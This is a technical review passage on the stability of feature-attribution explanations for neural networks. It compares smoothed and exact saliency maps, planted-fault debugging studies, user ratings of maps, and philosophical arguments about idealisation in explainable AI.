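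Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps of flower photographs before and after an alteration, and reported that 70 per cent of the results agreed with LENS and 30 per cent with the ordinary count. The way they sorted the answers favoured LENS. They treated an answer as agreeing with LENS if the participant found the maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the picture, or preferred the altered map. An answer agreed with the ordinary count only if the participant preferred the original.

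Whether a one-pixel shift is harmless also depends on what the attribution is used for. Someone looking for the region a network responded to can ignore the shift, but it matters to an engineer checking individual derivatives, because a strided filter can give neighbouring pixels derivatives of opposite sign.

The choice of measure also affects how much adversarial training appears to improve stability. On four smaller datasets, Kamath and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had more stable Integrated Gradients maps by both measures. They report that this advantage disappears on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage overlap for two ResNet-50 networks after random changes to the image. It includes DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a baseline input.

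| Explainer | Exact overlap, ordinary network | Exact overlap, adversarially trained | Within 3 pixels, ordinary network | Within 3 pixels, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 38 | 17 | 79 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 26 | 19 | 71 | 73 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 10 | 24 | 25 | 41 |
| DeepLIFT | 29 | 56 | 76 | 97 |

The advantage disappears for plain gradients but is large for DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. For Integrated Gradients, adversarial training makes the maps less stable by the exact count and slightly more stable by LENS. These figures come from one pair of networks and from random changes rather than a targeted attack, so they don't establish that dataset size is what matters. But they show that the same change in training can stabilise one explainer's maps and destabilise another's.

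### Does stability belong to the model or to the pair?

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that any claim that a model's explanations are stable should name the explainer, just as a claim of statistical significance should name the test. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and explained the networks' predictions with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. Both methods make heatmaps by using gradients to weight the activations of a late layer. LayerCAM gives each location its own weight, while Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight.

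For each X-ray, they compared the map from an early stage of training, when only the final layer had been trained on X-rays, with the map after all the layers had been adjusted. They kept the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They mainly measured the overlap between the bright areas of the two maps, and also reported the correlation between the full maps. Higher values mean the map changed less.

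| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. ResNet50V2 is last with both explainers when stability is measured by overlap, but first with both when it is measured by correlation. The ranking therefore depends more on the stability measure than on the explainer.

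The reversal is also weaker than it appears from the averages. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with 4 per cent of the test images, counts for more than half of each average. InceptionV3's entire lead under LayerCAM comes from tuberculosis. If every image counts equally, the lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, a difference they call negligible in their appendix. Switching explainers changes which network leads in only one of the five classes, pneumonia.

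The experiment also compares two versions of a network, not two similar inputs. Training changed the networks' inner layers between the two stages, so a faithful map may well have had to change too. A low overlap is therefore not evidence that the network or the explainer is unstable in the 2018 sense.

Their main claim still holds, and the ripple scorer supports it better. By the 2018 estimate, its gradients are far less stable than its difference attributions. Both come from the same model, so neither result describes the model alone. It is still possible to find a cause. If someone keeps the explainer fixed and replaces the model, any systematic change in stability comes from the model. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) uses that design for language models. It applies layer-wise relevance propagation to sets of 100 networks that differ only in the randomness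 of their training and all reach 100 per cent accuracy. On a simple task, the networks' explanations were quite similar.

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) checked whether differences between explanations match differences between models. They trained 85 models on house prices and on wine quality, and kept those whose errors were within 15 per cent of the best, 16 for house prices and 27 for wine quality. When SHAP gave two models different top features, the pair passed the test if each model's prediction moved more when its own top feature was shifted than when the other model's was. The top features differed in only 10 to 12 per cent of comparisons, and about 70 per cent of those cases failed the test. They conclude that such differences are often artefacts of the explainer.

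A correct SHAP value can still fail this test because SHAP measures contributions and the shift measures sensitivity. These can rank features differently, as they did for Ancona and colleagues' two investments. Spieker and colleagues also used only 50 test inputs per dataset. LIME named the same top feature for nearly every model, and they leave open whether one feature really dominates or LIME hides differences between the models.

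### Language models and sparse autoencoders

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two older text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, with four much larger language models from the Qwen and Llama families. The researchers removed each word in turn to find the one that mattered most, then altered the text and checked whether the top word had changed. It changed in 47 per cent of cases for the older networks and 12.5 per cent for the larger models, and the gap remained when they counted only cases where the label stayed the same. LIME, another explanation method, was also unstable in a check on 180 BERT cases, so the paper attributes the instability to the network rather than the explainer. But its printed formula compares the positions of the top words, so deleting an early word can count as a change even if the same word stays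 on top. Ties go to the leftmost word, so when a model is so certain that no single deletion affects its probability, the first word is always on top. These two rules could make the older networks look unstable and the larger ones stable. The older networks' rate was 83 per cent after word deletions but only about 3 per cent after replacement with synonyms, which keeps the positions. It was just as low after translation into German and back, which can move words, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

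Evidence suggests that the instability comes from the explainer in the case of sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activations into a long list of features, each meant to represent a concept. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed or added a single token (a word or part of a word) in texts given to Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. In most of their scenarios, this could substantially alter the list of active features while barely changing the language model's own activations. The autoencoder receives only those activations, so it must have magnified a small change. Part of the effect may come from the measure they used, because they often compared only the most active features, and a slight change near the cutoff can swap one feature for another. Retraining an autoencoder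 with a different random seed can also change its features, even though the language model stays the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that individual features depend on the seed, but the broader sets of directions they span are reproducible.

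## Whether exact detail helps debugging and stable structure helps understanding

In their 2018 answer, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola assumed, without testing, that exact detail helps people find faults in a model and that stable aspects help them understand it. Other researchers have since planted faults in networks to see whether attributions reveal them, and have asked people to rate maps that differ in stability.

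### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network they trained on these pictures learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted empty skies from empty forests with 97 per cent accuracy. An attribution map that reveals this fault should highlight the background, so they compared each map with a mask that assigned all attribution to the background. They measured the match with the structural similarity index, which compares the visual patterns of two images and equals 1 if the images are identical.

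Plain gradients scored 0.62 and SmoothGrad 0.63, averaged over 190 images. Both scored 0.83 with a second mask, which weighted the background by its attribution when the animal was absent. The choice of mask affected the scores far more than smoothing did. A squared version of SmoothGrad scored 0.063 with the first mask and 0.89 with the second, probably because squaring turns most of a map nearly black. The resulting map is very different from the first mask's evenly bright background but similar to the second mask, which was also made from a squared map.

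Mislabelled training data were harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training pictures, then compared two networks' maps of a mislabelled picture. One network was trained with the wrong label and the other with the correct one. For every explainer, the similarity between the two maps was from 0.73 to 0.99, so a person looking at one of them would be unlikely to spot the wrong label.

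They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predictions and maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
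| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the background classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants more firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, though mainly because its predictions were wrong.

This direct comparison shows almost no difference between exact and smoothed maps. But it is a weak test of the 2018 claim, because the planted fault fills the whole background, so a coarse map can reveal it as well as a detailed one. None of these experiments planted a fault in a few scattered pixels, where smoothing would be most likely to hide it.

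When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's upper layers, the maps hardly changed for Guided Backprop, an explainer that alters the gradient by blocking negative signals as they pass back through each ReLU. Its maps were stable, but useless for finding that fault. The researchers also compared maps for pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The two networks' gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for SmoothGrad, so smoothing made the wrong network easier to recognise by eye. With either explainer, the two networks' pixel rankings were almost completely uncorrelated, so a computer comparing the numbers could find a difference that a person might miss.

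### A tag nobody mentioned

In those experiments, the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered an engineer who does not know that a network for reading X-rays relies on a hospital's printed tag. They trained networks to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a network as faulty if adding the planted signal moved more than 85 per cent of suitable images into the associated class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

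An engineer needs the map to highlight the tag when the network relies on it, and only then. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched a mask of the tag. The gap is calculated from the published scores.

| Images | Explainer | Network relies on tag | Network ignores tag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Hand X-rays | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
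| Knee X-rays | Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Knee X-rays | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Dogs | Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Neither explainer is consistently better, and both often raise false alarms. In the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the network did not use the tag than when it did. Guided Backprop, which had failed to detect randomised layers, had the largest average gap of the four explainers tested, at 0.13. An inexact explainer can therefore be better at detecting one fault and completely fail to detect another.

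None of the explainers reliably revealed the blurred background. People can easily overlook this kind of fault, so an exact map that could show it would be especially valuable.

Adebayo and colleagues simulated an engineer who has never seen the tag by comparing the maps of faulty and normal networks on untagged images. They concluded that the maps would not alert the engineer to the tag. But the maps did differ, since their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for gradients and SmoothGrad, which is weak or slightly above weak on their scale. To interpret these figures, we would need to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ, which they did not report. An engineer with only one network also has nothing to compare it with.

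They then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers, as in the earlier study, and warned only some of them about possible faults. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned, while people who saw only predictions gave it a median of 4. The smoothed maps may have made people more cautious, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. The only group to reject the faulty classifier had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance. The study did not test plain gradients on people, so it can't show whether gradients would have done better.

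### Watermarks that a network has learned to ignore

A newer experiment suggests that some apparent successes were luck. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 pictures of each. In one training set, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In a second set, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it gave no clue to which animal was shown. A third set had no watermarks.

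Each network's test score is the fraction of random dog-cat pairs in which it gave the dog picture the higher "dog" score. The network trained with the misleading watermark scored 0.92 on similar test pictures, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. It had clearly learned to rely on the watermark, so its maps should have highlighted the watermark much more than the other networks' maps did.

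All five explainers strongly highlighted the watermark for every network, whether or not training had linked it to the animal. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained over 45 per cent of the variation in the share of importance given to the watermark area, while the link in training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector that has no access to the network.

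For the network trained without watermarks, the highlighting may be partly correct. Its score fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 on pictures with the misleading watermark, so the watermark did affect its output. The network trained on pictures where the watermark was equally common on both animals is better evidence of a false alarm, because its score was 0.89 to two decimals on every test set. But this network may still depend on the watermarked pixels, since the animal shows through them.

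The study did not include plain gradients or SmoothGrad. When Clark and colleagues encoded bright areas as small numbers instead of large ones, the explainers assigned much less importance to the watermark. Some explainers, such as Integrated Gradients, multiply by pixel values, which could account for part of the change. If so, plain gradients might behave differently.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) also planted a misleading background and found that a smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients outperformed the plain version. This suggests that smoothing can help with debugging, but squaring may account for some of the improvement. No planted-fault study has shown that exact maps help people find more faults than smoothed ones do.

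### One odd output and a fault that recurs

"Debugging" can mean finding out why a network gave one strange answer, or finding a fault that affects many answers.

The ripple scorer shows that an exact gradient may not help even with a single strange answer. At x1 = 0.495 and x2 = 0.0157, the score is 0.505, just over the threshold of 0.5, so the label is "yes". Without the ripple, the score would be 0.495 and the label "no". Yet the exact gradient at this point is (1, 0), because the ripple is at its peak and its slope is zero. The engineer would conclude that x2 had nothing to do with the answer. The difference explainer reveals the cause by giving x2 a contribution of 0.01, twice the score's margin over the threshold. An exact trace helps the engineer here only if it measures what happens when the feature is removed.

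Sometimes an attribution map of a wrong prediction cannot reveal the fault behind it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in training pictures so that the network used it to recognise sheep. It then applied Grad-CAM to a misclassified test picture, but the map could not show the patch because the picture did not contain it. An engineer has to examine the training data to find such a fault.

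A recurring fault is easier to find by averaging maps across many images. Suppose a model gives an unreliable region of an X-ray 0.2 too much importance on average, but the region's importance varies randomly from image to image with a standard deviation of 1. One map cannot show the excess. Across 400 independent images, the standard error of the average falls to 1/√400, or 0.05, which is a quarter of the excess, so the average can be stable even when the individual maps are not.

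Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, use this idea to check whether a medical network relies on signs of a patient's sex. They divide each image into regions, average the attribution in each region, rank the regions, and take each region's median rank across all the test images. They do this for the network under test, for one trained on balanced data, and for one trained to predict sex. If the tested network's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is, the tested network may be using the same cues as the sex predictor.

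They tested the method on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. Its results were stable when they retrained the networks or divided the data differently, but changed with the strength of the misleading association. Reducing the influence of the suspicious regions also improved accuracy for the worst-served group. The comparison with a balanced network matters because averaging removes only random errors. If an explainer highlights every watermark, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment, averaging a thousand maps will make the false alarm look more certain.

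The method still requires someone to suspect that sex matters. An engineer who doesn't suspect a particular feature can group similar maps and inspect each group. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) traces this approach to work from 2019 and develops it by grouping recurring spatial patterns. Someone debugging recurring faults therefore needs stable structure, which the 2018 answer reserved for understanding. But this structure comes from many images, and smoothing the map of a single image may not reveal it.

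### Steadier maps and the people who rated them

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* provides the best recent evidence on whether people prefer stable maps. It compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra block that blurs the activations of an early layer. Abrupt changes inside a network can make its gradient change abruptly too, and the blurring discourages them. Unlike SmoothGrad, the blurring is part of the network, so the maps from the three networks describe different models.

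The ordinary network's maps changed the most when random noise was added to the input. Adversarial training made the maps more stable, and blurring generally made them even more stable. The results differed for relative output stability, where lower scores are better.

| Data and explainer | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
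| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and ImageNette has ten classes from ImageNet. Gaussian blurring scored better than adversarial training in every comparison, but the ordinary network scored better than both. A median filter used in place of the Gaussian blur scored better than the ordinary network for gradients on Fashion-MNIST (10.01) and ImageNette (2.55).

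The paper concludes that adversarial training can make explanations less stable relative to the output. This result may come partly from the measure, because the score rises if adversarial training simply makes the logits move less. Adversarial training also concentrated the attribution in fewer pixels, which worsens the measure's problem with dividing by numbers near zero.

The steadier networks were less accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.9 per cent to 80.5 with adversarial training alone and to 80.8 with adversarial training and blurring. On ImageNette, it fell from 96.3 per cent to 70.8 and 66.6 respectively. In a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels, the blurred networks' maps were about as faithful as those of the adversarially trained networks, and sometimes more so, but the test measured each map's faithfulness to its own network.

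In the study, 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision then viewed gradient maps from the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, without knowing which network had produced which map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and on whether it made them trust the classification.

| Network | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
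|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

These are clear preferences, although blurring added very little trust beyond adversarial training. Participants described the ordinary maps as too noisy and praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object. But nobody asked them to predict what a network would do with a new picture, or to identify what it relied on. They could have found a map easy to understand and still drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

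Participants gave higher trust ratings to the classifications of networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate overall, which is a reason to be cautious about such ratings. Yeh and colleagues' experiment with birds, frogs and captions did test what people had learned, and SmoothGrad gave no clear advantage over plain gradients. The evidence that people like stable maps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that such maps help them understand a model.

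### Why a false simplification can still explain

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) makes a philosophical case for leaving things out of an explanation. It argues that explainers such as LIME can provide understanding even though they replace a complicated network with a simple model that works differently and sometimes gives different answers. Critics say these differences make the explanations mere rationalisations. Fleisher replies that scientists gain understanding from idealisations, which deliberately misrepresent what they describe.

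The ideal gas law is the standard example. It relates the pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount n of a gas by PV = nRT, where R is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they did not interact. This is false, but leaving out the interactions shows that they make little difference to the result at low pressure and high temperature.

Fleisher identifies three benefits of such misrepresentations. They make a model simple enough to grasp, they mark factors that make no important difference, and they let people concentrate on one causal pattern among many. The third benefit can justify leaving out factors that do matter. For example, biologists explain why vampire bats share food by imagining an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, but the assumptions make it easier to see how sharing can benefit the bats that share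 in the long run.

LIME can have the same benefits. It sets the importance of many patches to zero, and its linear formula is easier to follow than a deep network. If LIME greys out the animal and leaves only the background, a developer can see that the network has learned the wrong thing. The developer is then debugging with a simplified explanation, so the argument does not support strictly reserving simplicity for understanding and detail for debugging.

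The argument shows that a false explanation can provide understanding, but not that any particular one does. Fleisher acknowledges that explainers often disagree and that attackers can manipulate some of them, and says that the explainers' models need the same kinds of support as scientific models. The false part of an explanation also may not contribute anything to understanding. Someone who learns from the attribution (1, 0) that x1 drives the ripple scorer's broad trend has learned something true, and the false zero for x2 may only make it easier to see.

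*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) proposes a way to test whether a simplification is acceptable. One test is to remove the features that are irrelevant according to the explanation and check whether the model's decision stays the same. Suppose x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x2 covers many full cycles of the ripple. Removing x2 then changes the label for only about 0.6 per cent of inputs, those with scores close to the threshold. By this test, (1, 0) is a good explanation for the other 99.4 per cent but a bad one for the input with x1 = 0.495.

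A probabilistic version of the test would accept an explanation that passed often enough. Sullivan suggests that this may be appropriate for debugging, but that a person affected by a decision may want its actual reason, not the most probable one. This nearly reverses the 2018 answer, because an engineer looking for a general fault can accept occasional errors but a person seeking to understand one decision cannot.

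Sullivan's main reply to the comparison with physics is that the gas law succeeds largely because the people who use it know enough physics to see where it departs from reality. Many people who receive explanations of AI decisions know little about machine learning, so they may assume the network ignored a pixel that is shown as dark.

To save computation, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This placed too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. A smoothed saliency map could mislead in a similar way if users weren't told that the smoothing had hidden fine patterns. Telling them the size of the changes that the map describes would help, if they understood what this meant.

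### The scientist and the second applicant

The 2018 answer would give some users the opposite of what they need. Subhash and colleagues describe a scientist studying a model that accurately predicts how proteins interact. Since the scientist is interested in the phenomenon, the 2018 answer would provide only the stable aspects. But the scientist may prefer a long list with false leads to a short one that misses a discovery, because domain knowledge can rule out the false leads later.

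For example, suppose 20 features matter. A detailed explanation lists 200 features, including 18 of those 20, while a stable one lists 15, including 10 of them. If the penalty is 1 for checking a false lead and 50 for missing a real feature, the total is 182 + 100 = 282 for the detailed list and 5 + 500 = 505 for the stable one, so the scientist should choose the detailed list. If the penalty for missing a feature is only 10, the totals become 202 and 105, and the stable list is better. The right amount of detail depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, even for people with the same general purpose.

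Subhash and colleagues note that a loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a short list without false positives, because acting on a wrong item wastes effort and leaves the decision unchanged. That favours leaving out unreliable features, but it does not justify leaving out a feature that decided the applicant's case, even if it would not matter to most other applicants.

The applicant might also pass the explanation on to a friend with almost the same finances. Subhash and colleagues warn that people often assume an explanation also applies to similar-looking inputs, and may make bad decisions as a result. With the decision tree from *ExSum*, the exact explanation for an applicant at 2.99 is wrong for a friend at 3.01, so they need both the exact rule and the range over which it holds.

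An engineer can make the same mistake by treating the attribution map of one X-ray as a guide to the next X-ray. Bove and colleagues note that the effect of an unstable explanation depends partly on what its user knows about the explainer. Someone who expects similar cases to have similar explanations may see a sudden change as proof that the system is unfair and reject it. They also describe proposals to measure an explanation's stability and show it to the user as a form of uncertainty. The applicant could then keep the exact reason, and the friend would be warned not to rely on it.
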